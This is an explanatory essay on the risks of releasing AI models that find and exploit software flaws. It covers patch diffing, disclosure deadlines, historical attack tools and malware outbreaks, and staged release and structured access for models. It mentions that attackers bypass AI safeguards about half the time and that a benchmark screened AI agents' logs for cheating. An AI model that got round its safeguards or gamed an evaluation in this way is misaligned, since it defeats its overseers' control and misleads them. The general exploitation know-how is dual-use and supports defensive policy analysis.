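# Releasing AI systems that find and exploit software flaws: collateral damage, disclosure and release norms

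## How a software flaw becomes an attack, and what a release changes

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into an attack. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it used to take skilled people weeks. Some AI systems can now do both. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how one of them, Claude Mythos Preview from the US developer Anthropic, works. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests those guesses, and returns a report with a working exploit.

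The developer of an AI system that finds and exploits software flaws must decide who may use it and in what form. This decision affects people who had no part in it, because a model that can find flaws in one company's product can also find them in other people's. Collateral damage here means harm from a release to people and systems that neither the developer nor the intended users meant to affect. The harm a careless release does, and the release and access practices that can limit it, depend on how an attack develops and how much time attackers and defenders each need.

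Attackers already relied heavily on software flaws before these models arrived. In the yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, a US telecoms company, exploited vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years, Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports. Information Security Buzz gives the shares as 31% and 13%. In data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, exploits have been the most common way in for six years and accounted for 32% of intrusions in 2025, according to Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Mandiant's at the end of that year, so both provide a baseline from before the strongest of the new models. Kutscher explicitly declines to call 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

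### One flaw, two paths

Suppose a free library for reading image files contains a flaw. A picture with a false size in its header makes the library write past the end of the memory it has reserved, and a skilled attacker can use that to run commands on the machine. Browsers, phone apps and a hospital's scan archive all include the library. Its maintainers are a small group of volunteers. The days given below are also illustrative.

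| Day | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An attacker finds the flaw | A researcher finds the same flaw and reports it |
| 3 | The attacker has a working exploit | The maintainers confirm the report |
| 4 | The attacker breaks into the first victims | The maintainers start on a patch |
| 10 | The break-ins go on | The patch is ready for testing |
| 21 | A second attacker downloads the patch and studies it | The maintainers ship the patch |
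| 23 | The second attacker has an exploit too | The quickest users have installed the patch |
| 64 | Both attack whoever remains exposed | Half of the users have installed the patch |
| 150 | Both still find victims | Most users have installed the patch; some never will |

An exploit has to work against only one version of the library, and if it sometimes crashes the target, the attacker can try again. A patch must not break any of the products that depend on the library, so the maintainers have to test it, and even a good patch protects nobody until it is installed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a mathematical game, with the same unequal sequences of steps for attacker and defender. Installation is slower still for a shared library. The hospital cannot install the maintainers' patch itself; the company that sold it the archive must first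 add the new version to its product, test the product and ship an update.

From day 4 to day 21 the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists when attackers first use it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that has held since 2021. That count covers only the cases that somebody detected and disclosed. Mosk cites research in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone noticed the attack. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated minus seven days, which means the first attack comes, on average, a week before the patch. That mean can include only flaws that attackers did exploit, and most flaws are never exploited.

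On day 21 the flaw becomes a known (patched) flaw. It is public and can be repaired, but it is still present wherever users have not installed the patch. The patch now helps a second attacker who did not know about the flaw. He can compare the software before and after the patch, a technique called patch diffing, to find the lines that changed and work out the mistake they correct.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can use a patch to exploit the flaw it fixes. For each of 100 real vulnerabilities from 53 widely used open-source projects, agents received the vulnerable and patched programs in compiled form, with no source code or description of the flaw. An exploit counted only if the agent broke into a running copy of the vulnerable program and retrieved a secret file, and the researchers read the logs to exclude cheating. The best agent, OpenAI's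 Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered the right flaw in 88 tasks and exploited it in 20. On a subset of 20 tasks, it succeeded in 25% with the patched program and 10% without it.

That compares only two tasks with five, which is limited evidence for a general claim, though the result is consistent with what human attackers have long done. The main experiments also ran with the developers' safeguards off, so they measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get. When the researchers turned on the usual protections that compilers add, Codex repeated only two of its 20 successes.

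With open-source software, an attacker who works from the fix may not need to wait for an announcement, because the fix appears in a public code repository. In the dataset behind *PoCEvolve* (2026), a system that generates exploits from such fixes, 97.1% of the flaws were fixed before they were publicly disclosed, with a median gap of 18 days. During that gap, anyone who reads the repository closely can learn of the flaw before most of the software's users do.

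The long tail in the table is realistic. Verizon's 2026 study, as reported by SecurityWeek, found that the median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43. The 43-day figure is the basis for day 64 above. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities under known attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to deal with, so some of the decline is probably due more to the increased workload than to neglect.

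A capable model can shorten nearly every step in the table. It can find the flaw for either side, write the exploit or the patch, and help with testing. It does much less to speed up installation. A hospital that cannot restart its scanners on a weekday still has to wait to install a patch, whoever wrote it. Landolt and colleagues therefore assume that the pace of installation stays the same however good the AI becomes. Because of this delay, the fact that the same model also helps defenders does not settle whether to release it.

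### Telling the vendor first

Coordinated disclosure is the established way to give defenders a head start. The finder tells the vendor (the company or group that makes the software) first, and tells the public only once a fix is available or an agreed deadline, customarily 90 days, has passed. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such cases, describes the process from discovery through reporting, validation, repair and public notice to deployment. A coordinator may join when the finder cannot reach the vendor or when the flaw affects many vendors' products. The flaw normally receives a CVE, a standard public identifier, when it is disclosed. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability has one record so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same one.

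An older name for coordinated disclosure is "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises against the term, because vendors think it irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch and finders think it irresponsible to leave a flaw unfixed. Mosk cites a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras, which found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. But users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and a vendor without a deadline has less reason to fix it quickly.

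Landolt and colleagues say coordinated disclosure works under three conditions: attackers do not already know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone else rediscovers it, and turning the released patch into an exploit takes longer than installing it. CERT/CC has long warned people who find flaws that others can find them too. AI makes rediscovery more likely by making flaws cheaper to find, and faster patch diffing makes the last condition harder to meet.

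### What a developer can release, and what control remains

Disclosure rules developed around the details of single flaws. People can also release an exploit, a tool that automates attacks, or a model. These differ in how much they enable others to do and in how much control whoever releases them keeps afterward.

Publishing the details of a software flaw lets people who can write exploits attack it. Publishing the exploit itself, often as "proof-of-concept" code meant to demonstrate the problem, removes the need for that skill. The details and the exploit both lose most of their value to attackers once users have patched the flaw, but a tool that finds and exploits flaws stays useful for longer. The newest of these tools are agent frameworks, which let a language model plan and carry out a series of actions using hacking programs. A framework needs a model to work, and its users can switch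 to a better one later without help from the framework's author.

A model that finds flaws for itself is the most general of the four, because it can still look for others after one is patched. What its developer can do after release depends mainly on whether it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. If the developer keeps them on its own servers and sells access, it can apply safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to prevent misuse) and set up tiered access, with more permissive versions for users who pass stricter checks. If it publishes the weights for download, known as releasing open weights, anyone can run and alter the model. The language model GLM-5.3 was released this way in 2026.

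| Released item | Can its author recall it? | Can its author monitor use? | Can its author limit it to some users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a flaw | No, once public | Hardly | Yes, by telling only the vendor at first |
| Exploit | No, once public | Hardly; victims may notice attacks | Yes, by private sharing or sale |
| Tool or agent framework | Not the copies that people have downloaded | Only if it depends on the author's servers | Yes if licensed to vetted customers, no if free to download |
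| Model on the developer's servers | Yes, by ending access | Yes | Yes |
| Model with open weights | No | Not on users' own machines | No |

The entries for hosted models describe what a developer can do, but its safeguards may still fail. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore layer protections, so that monitoring may catch a request that the model was trained to refuse but didn't. They can also repair a safeguard the day after it fails, which they can't do once other people have copies of the weights.

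The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that open-weight models help research and innovation, but that the freedom to modify them also makes it easier for malicious users to remove their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders and are irreversible once the weights are released, and therefore treats misuse as a shared international problem. Defenders of open release can point to the people whom selective access leaves out, such as independent researchers or the volunteers behind the image library, who can run an open model on their own code without anyone's permission.

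Limiting a release to certain users protects the public only if those users are chosen well. Google's analysts attributed more of 2025's zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell intrusion tools to paying clients, than to traditional state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that access to zero-days is widening, even though these vendors restrict their sales.

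### How the damage reaches outsiders

Flaws in shared components spread harm most widely because vendors build products from other people's parts. A flaw in the image library is also a flaw in every browser, app and archive that includes it, and each vendor has to repair its own product. A release that helps someone attack the library therefore exposes companies that may not know they use it. CERT/CC notes that cases with more parties take longer to resolve and leak more easily. This makes flaws in shared components the hardest to keep secret while vendors prepare repairs, although they need that time most.

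Attackers can also reach organizations through their service providers. A firm that runs software for a thousand customers often holds keys to their systems, and Kutscher describes attackers who break into such firms, steal the keys and use them to enter the customers' systems. Verizon's 2025 report found a third party involved in 30% of breaches, twice the previous share, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Theft of a vendor's source code can also put its customers at risk later. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which the operators could search for new flaws to use against those companies' customers.

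Some attacks spread beyond their intended target. An attack program that copies itself between machines will enter any system with the same flaw, whoever owns it. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese espionage groups are sharing exploits more readily, and that separate groups are using flaws sooner after disclosure. Attacks can also harm firms that were never breached. Mosk cites economic research that traced such effects through supply chains and the payment system.

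The last route needs no attacker, because people with an AI system can send maintainers more reports than the maintainers can read. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how this happened to cURL, a networking tool in billions of devices. About 15% of the security reports it received used to be valid. In 2025 that share fell to 5% while the number of reports reached a record, and early in 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty among the other programmes that closed because of backlogs.

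The reports have since improved, but the maintainers' workload has not fallen. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's founder, said the maintainers were now "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports". Even good reports need checking, and AI-generated material needs more. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers reject 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, the test cases meant to show that a bug is real, compared with 5.14% of others. For the volunteers who maintain the image library, this checking uses up part of the time between the report and the patch.

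## Up to 2018: disclosure deadlines and publicly released attack tools

Long before AI systems reported flaws, people disagreed about how much time maintainers should have before a flaw is made public. One camp practised full disclosure, publishing flaws at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with a working exploit. Its supporters argued that attackers might already know about the flaw, that administrators who knew about it could at least switch off the vulnerable program, and that vendors only fixed flaws quickly when they were embarrassed by them. The other camp wanted finders to report flaws privately and let the vendor decide when to publish, because publishing before a fix gives an attack to people who could not have found it themselves.

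Google Project Zero (2019), the Google flaw-hunting team's account of its own rules, says that for over a decade its researchers reported flaws privately and left the timing to vendors. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

### Deadlines as a compromise

In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It could publish earlier or later if the flaw was under active attack, or was unusually serious or trivial. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still states the 45-day rule in almost the same words.

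Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and Anthropic adopted the same default in 2026 for flaws its models find. (China, by contrast, began requiring vendors in 2021 to report flaws to the government within two days.) In 2015, after publishing Apple and Microsoft flaws that the companies had not fixed in time, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that name a patch date (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default even when a patch came early (ITPro, *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). Since 2021, if a vendor ships a patch in time, Project Zero has waited a further 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, it cuts the 90 days to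 seven.

The 2025 revision concerns shared components like the image library, where a supplier's fix takes time to reach other firms' products. Willis (2025), announcing the revision for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero now publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline about a week or less after reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Firms downstream then know that a fix is coming and can ask for it. Willis concedes that vendors with nobody downstream get unwelcome attention for no benefit, but says they account for a minority of the team's reports. The policy was still on trial in November 2026.

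Willis also says that the announcements will not help attackers, because any complex program has flaws and knowing that one exists doesn't help to find it. That is reasonable if searching a product takes weeks of skilled work, but the product's name is more useful to an attacker who can have a capable model do the search. The trial also covers reports from Big Sleep, Google's own AI system for finding flaws.

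By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since the grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238, about one in eight, within the extra 14 days. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's figures on its own policy, and they include no comparison with vendors that faced no deadline. The team also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over other people's, so vendors may have achieved part of the gain by delaying fixes for flaws without a deadline.

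It defends publishing flaws that are still unfixed at the deadline by arguing that this barely helps attackers. A typical report covers only one of the chain of flaws that a real attack needs. Someone able to build the rest could usually have found another flaw anyway, and a patch tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. This argument depends on exploits being difficult to write. It no longer holds if an AI system can complete the chain for an unskilled attacker, even if the deadline still pushes vendors to fix flaws.

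### Why the best deadline lies between zero and forever

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model the compromise economically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A social planner, in practice a body like CERT/CC, first sets the protected period, the time before the flaw becomes public. The vendor then decides when to release its patch. The planner considers both the users' losses to attackers and the vendor's expense in making the patch. The vendor bears all of that expense but only part of the users' losses, for example when customers leave. Left alone, it therefore patches later than the planner would like.

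A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the deadline changes this. Let *T* be the deadline and *τ* the day on which the patch ships. Haste is expensive, so making the patch costs 3,600/*τ*. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers may know it and users lose 1 a day. Once it is public and unpatched, they lose 40 a day:

users' losses = min(*τ*, *T*) + 40 × max(0, *τ* − *T*)

The vendor bears a tenth of those losses, so it picks the *τ* that minimises 3,600/*τ* + 0.1 × users' losses. The planner, who knows how the vendor will react, picks the *T* that minimises 3,600/*τ* + users' losses.

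| Deadline | Vendor patches on day | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: immediate publication | 30 | 120 | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| 30 days | 30 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Publication only after a patch | 190 | 19 | 190 | 209 |

Immediate publication makes the vendor hurry, but it leaves users exposed to everyone for 30 days. Without the threat of publication, the vendor takes more than six months to release a patch. With a deadline in between, the vendor releases it on the last permitted day, because each further day would cost the vendor 4 and save it less than that. The total cost is lowest with a 60-day deadline, where releasing the patch one day sooner would cost exactly as much as it would save users.

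In the full model, Arora, Telang and Xu find that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch, and that the planner gains leverage when some users can protect themselves with a workaround. The toy version leaves out slow installation.

AI systems can shorten or lengthen the best deadline by changing these inputs. In the example, it falls to 30 days if attackers with AI rediscover secret flaws so often that users lose 4 a day before publication instead of 1, or if AI cuts the cost of a patch to a quarter. But it rises to 120 days if volunteer maintainers receive so many reports that each patch costs four times as much. Some deadline is still justified in all of these cases, but there is no particular reason for it to be 90 days.

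Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who decides whether searching for flaws is worth the effort. If zero-days are hard to find, the hacker prefers to wait for a vendor's update and attack those who have not installed it, so disclosure makes the attack possible. Disclosure can be the best policy only when zero-days are easy to find, since the hacker will then attack with or without it. Landolt and colleagues build on this result, arguing that as AI reduces the effort of searching towards zero, keeping quiet about a flaw stops protecting anyone.

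### Does finding flaws help at all?

Models of this kind assume that repairing a flaw is worthwhile. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla found that the evidence mostly did not support this assumption.

Imagine a researcher who has found a flaw that nobody else knows. If she discloses it, the vendor announces the flaw and the fix together, and attackers go after everyone slow to install it. Call the cost of those public attacks *C*pub. If she keeps quiet, there is some probability *p* that an attacker later finds the same flaw. He uses it privately for a while, at a cost *C*priv, and then it becomes public anyway. Disclosure lowers the expected losses only if

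*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

Suppose private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones. Then disclosure pays only if the chance of rediscovery exceeds 80%.

Rescorla estimated the chance that someone else would rediscover a flaw from the rate at which people found flaws in software of a given age. If people were using up a limited supply of flaws, discoveries should become rarer as a release gets older. He found little sign of this in 1,391 flaws from a public database. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even when he pooled the data in a way that exaggerates any decline, flaws had a half-life of about 2.5 or 3.5 years (the paper gives both figures). If the supply is nearly endless, the chance that anyone rediscovers a particular flaw is close to zero, and disclosure simply adds attacks.

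Slow depletion does not by itself make disclosure worthwhile, because silence at least postpones the damage. Rescorla discounted future costs at standard rates of 3% to 12% a year, which put the present cost of silence at 89% to 66% of the cost of an attacker finding the flaw today. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if private attacks do at least an eighth as much damage as public ones at the low rate, or about half as much at the high rate.

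The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that rediscovery had not been studied enough to settle the question. Rescorla also set aside the pressure that publicity puts on vendors because there was no good data on it, but Project Zero's later figures suggest that the pressure is real. The evidence on depletion is still divided. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites work that found no clear depletion in mature software and other work that found a decline in flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

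In assuming a random order of discovery, Rescorla supposed that different researchers probe different parts of a program. Two people who give the same code to the same AI model are much less independent. If they tend to get the same findings, rediscovery is more likely and staying silent about a flaw is a worse choice, even for someone who accepts the rest of Rescorla's argument.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files downloaded to 11 million real computers for malicious programs that had exploited known flaws before anyone disclosed them. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used as zero-days between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

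This is weaker evidence for Rescorla's worry about public attacks than it seems, because the study counted attacks rather than measuring damage. Most of the earlier attacks hit few computers, which suggests that attackers had picked their targets, and one such intrusion may do more damage than a thousand random infections. Part of the rise may also come from better detection, because anti-virus firms write signatures once they know about a flaw. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the study does not show what happens after disclosure of a flaw that only its finder knew about. The study also provides the best argument against keeping flaws secret, because attacks went on for an average of 312 days (median eight months) before disclosure, while victims had no patch and almost no way to notice.

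### When a deadline protects users

Landolt and colleagues' three conditions summarize these findings: attackers do not yet know about the flaw, the patch is released before anyone rediscovers it, and users install the patch before attackers can find the flaw by patch diffing.

Bilge and Dumitras show that attackers sometimes know about a flaw long before it is reported. No deadline, however short, helps people attacked before the report, which is why both CERT/CC and Project Zero move faster once they see attacks. Lbath and colleagues give an estimate that others find only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. If those discoveries are spread evenly over the year, that is about 1.4% in 90 days, a risk worth taking for a tested patch. Project Zero believes attackers find the flaws it reports "regularly enough" to matter, though it admits it cannot measure how often. Both views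 rest on evidence from a period when finding flaws took skills that few people had.

Installation was slow even then. Lbath and colleagues note that a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Until it was installed, users were protected only to the extent that patch diffing was difficult, and Landolt and colleagues say that this work now takes hours instead of days or weeks. Although attackers could therefore move faster, the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably by 2026 in the public records that Lbath and colleagues examined. Attackers may not yet need the extra speed, or the records may lag behind their activity.

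### SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Disclosure deadlines did not apply to attack tools, because no single vendor could make such tools harmless. The best-known early dispute was over SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released free on the internet in April 1995. SATAN scanned a network for a short list of known weaknesses, such as badly configured file sharing, and explained how to fix each one, but it did not break in. Newspapers still compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to strangers, and Farmer and his employer, Silicon Graphics, parted company over it. Farmer and Venema argued that intruders already had such tools and that administrators needed to see their networks as an intruder would.

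The wave of break-ins did not come. SATAN's developers had announced the release date, and CERT/CC examined a pre-release version and told administrators beforehand which holes it would look for. Other people soon published programs that detected its scans. The hoped-for clean-up was disappointing. At the end of 1996, Farmer tested about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers, and judged that over 60% had serious weaknesses. Nobody measured attacks with and without SATAN, so the case does not prove that it was harmless.

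Administrators could read the whole list of what SATAN checked and fix those flaws in advance. No one can draw up such a list for a model that looks for new flaws, so SATAN does not prove that alarm about AI systems is overblown. The practice of announcing a release and letting a coordinator examine the tool first can also be followed for AI systems.

In 2003 the American researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free framework for breaking into computers. It keeps exploits separate from payloads, the code that runs on a machine after an exploit succeeds. A user chooses an exploit and a payload, enters the target's address and starts the attack. Critics feared that it would let people without any skill break into systems. Its defenders answered that criminals traded exploits anyway, and that administrators could run an exploit to check whether a patch worked instead of trusting the vendor.

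Both sides turned out to be right. Metasploit became a standard tool for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, but it also helped criminals. In October 2008 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows, and in November a self-copying program called Conficker began using that flaw to spread to millions of machines. Researchers at the anti-virus firm McAfee reported in January 2009 that Conficker used exploit code from Metasploit. Other exploits for the flaw were circulating, so Conficker might well have appeared without Metasploit, perhaps later or in a cruder form.

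People had to write each Metasploit exploit by hand, and most of the exploits attacked flaws that already had patches. Anyone could read the code, so security firms could update their products to recognise it. A model that writes a new exploit for each target makes such detection less effective. Metasploit's record is a better guide to the free agent frameworks of 2026, which also package known techniques for less skilled users, than to the models those frameworks use.

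Raphael Mudge began selling Cobalt Strike in 2012 to penetration testers who wanted to imitate an intruder who quietly controls many machines for weeks. Its owner, a company now called Fortra, vets customers and charges thousands of dollars a year for a licence. Criminals still got hold of it by cracking the licence protection and passing copies around. The security firm Proofpoint saw attackers' use of the tool rise by 161% from 2019 to 2020. Microsoft linked cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

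In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security warnings among healthcare organisations, obtained a US federal court order in New York to disrupt servers on which criminals ran cracked copies of Fortra's attack tool, Cobalt Strike. The order rested partly on copyright infringement. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave internet providers 690 addresses that hosted such copies, and the providers took down 593. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years, but some attackers had moved to rival tools, including free ones such as Sliver.

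Licensing slowed the spread of Cobalt Strike but did not prevent it, and its owner, Fortra, could still act against cracked copies more than a decade after the first sale. An AI developer that hosts its model is in a stronger position than Fortra, because customers never receive a copy to crack. If the developer publishes the model's weights, there may be no server for a court to shut down, which leaves it in a weaker position than Fortra.

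### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. It let an attacker run commands on another machine without a password or anyone clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it and used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit.

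| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch, numbered MS17-010 | 0 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

Defenders therefore had a month to patch before the leak and nearly two months before the first major attack. The second period is longer than the 43 days the median organisation took to finish patching in Verizon's most recent study, but it was still too short for many organisations.

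WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. Within days Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts in England. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Some of the disrupted trusts had no infected machines, but had shut down systems as a precaution or could no longer exchange records with infected trusts. The government later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. Most of the computers infected worldwide ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released the patch in March. Microsoft released a free patch for the older Windows XP only after the attack had begun. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, halted the spread on the day it began, partly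 by luck, when he registered a web address that the program checked before it ran.

NotPetya did more damage. The attackers, whom the US and British governments later identified as Russian military hackers, broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent NotPetya to its customers as an update. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. Once it had infected one machine in a network, it spread to others using EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from memory, using a technique from Mimikatz, a free tool that a French programmer had released in 2011 to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. It could use those passwords to log in to computers that had the patch, so a company could lose all its machines even if it had left only one unpatched.

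This harmed firms that had no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and put its losses at up to $300 million. FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, estimated that customers of the firms whose computers failed lost about four times as much profit as the firms themselves.

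WannaCry and NotPetya show that a patch guarantees little protection when an exploit spreads by itself, and how much harm outsiders can suffer. They cannot show how often the deliberate release of an AI model would end this way, because neither attack used AI and the exploit behind them, EternalBlue, was stolen. For an AI developer, the closest parallel is the theft of a model's weights, which would be harder to remedy. The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue used, so it could tell Microsoft what to fix, and one patch closed it. A developer that loses or publishes a model can warn vendors only about the flaws it has already used the model to find.

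## 2019 to March 2026: staged release, open weights and the first AI attack tools

AI developers began to restrict access to their models in 2019, an idea they took from software security. That February the US laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, but published only a much smaller version. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it and posed no direct threat to software, but OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing emails. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), presents the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure and notes that the cybersecurity field had long debated similar decisions.

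The analogy was loose, because a researcher who holds back a software flaw is waiting for a vendor's patch, and no patch protects people from convincing fake text. OpenAI hoped that a delay would give researchers time to study misuse and readers time to become more sceptical. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI called this staged release, and it could see how people had used each model before it published a stronger one.

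Outside researchers studied the larger versions in the meantime. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The best programs for detecting machine-written text were right more than 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The findings made during the delay were not reassuring, but OpenAI released the full model anyway.

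OpenAI's main reason was that it had seen little misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored online forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, mostly just after the press coverage, but they showed little technical skill. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would miss states and sophisticated criminals. It also could not tell whether the delay had prevented misuse or there had been little to prevent.

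### The objections to withholding GPT-2

Critics said withholding the model would slow honest researchers without stopping anyone else. Sam Bowman of New York University called it a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that it hurt students and academics with the fewest resources. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, thought OpenAI had done the right thing but had explained it badly.

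Copying GPT-2 was not expensive. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on fast.ai's site, estimated that training it in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps double with trial and error. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. None had yet published the full-size version, and one student dropped his plan to do so after talking to other researchers. Then a group at Brown University released its own copy before OpenAI's final stage. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, points out that delaying release depends on the model being hard to replicate. OpenAI had claimed only that it could limit who copied the model first, not that it could prevent copying, and it achieved that narrower aim for about six months.

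Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, call for a different response from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible, so the best policy is to publicise it. His example was Photoshop, which he said did little damage because everybody had heard of it.

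Zhang classed GPT-2 as a deceptive technology, which seems right. By his test, though, an AI system that writes exploits looks closer to the destructive technologies, even though it works through software. Knowing that such systems exist doesn't protect the owner of a vulnerable server until somebody finds the flaw and she installs the patch. The calm after GPT-2's release is therefore weak evidence about releasing a hacking model.

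*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed having a neutral board choose the early users, partly because auditors might keep quiet about bad results if the developer could cut off their access.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, thought staged release restricted harmless uses as well as misuse. OpenAI had held back the larger GPT-2 models to prevent misuse, but the smaller ones were worse at everything. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) extends the argument to any release of model weights. Weights are information, and a developer can't share just enough of it to permit only the good uses, because a user who knows enough to run the model can do anything with it. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but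 anyone determined enough could find a substitute for that code online.

But a model is also a tool, which people can use without owning. Structured access therefore usually means hosting the model, setting rules on its use, and preventing users from altering or copying the model to get round them. Shevlane's example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs call the model. OpenAI reviewed applications built on GPT-3 and could cut off customers who broke the rules.

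One objection is that this gives AI companies a lot of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could make the access decisions. He added that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that the people who gain most from a freely available technology are often already powerful. That last point fits his example, worker surveillance, better than it fits software repair, where a volunteer maintainer with a good model could fix flaws that no company would pay to fix.

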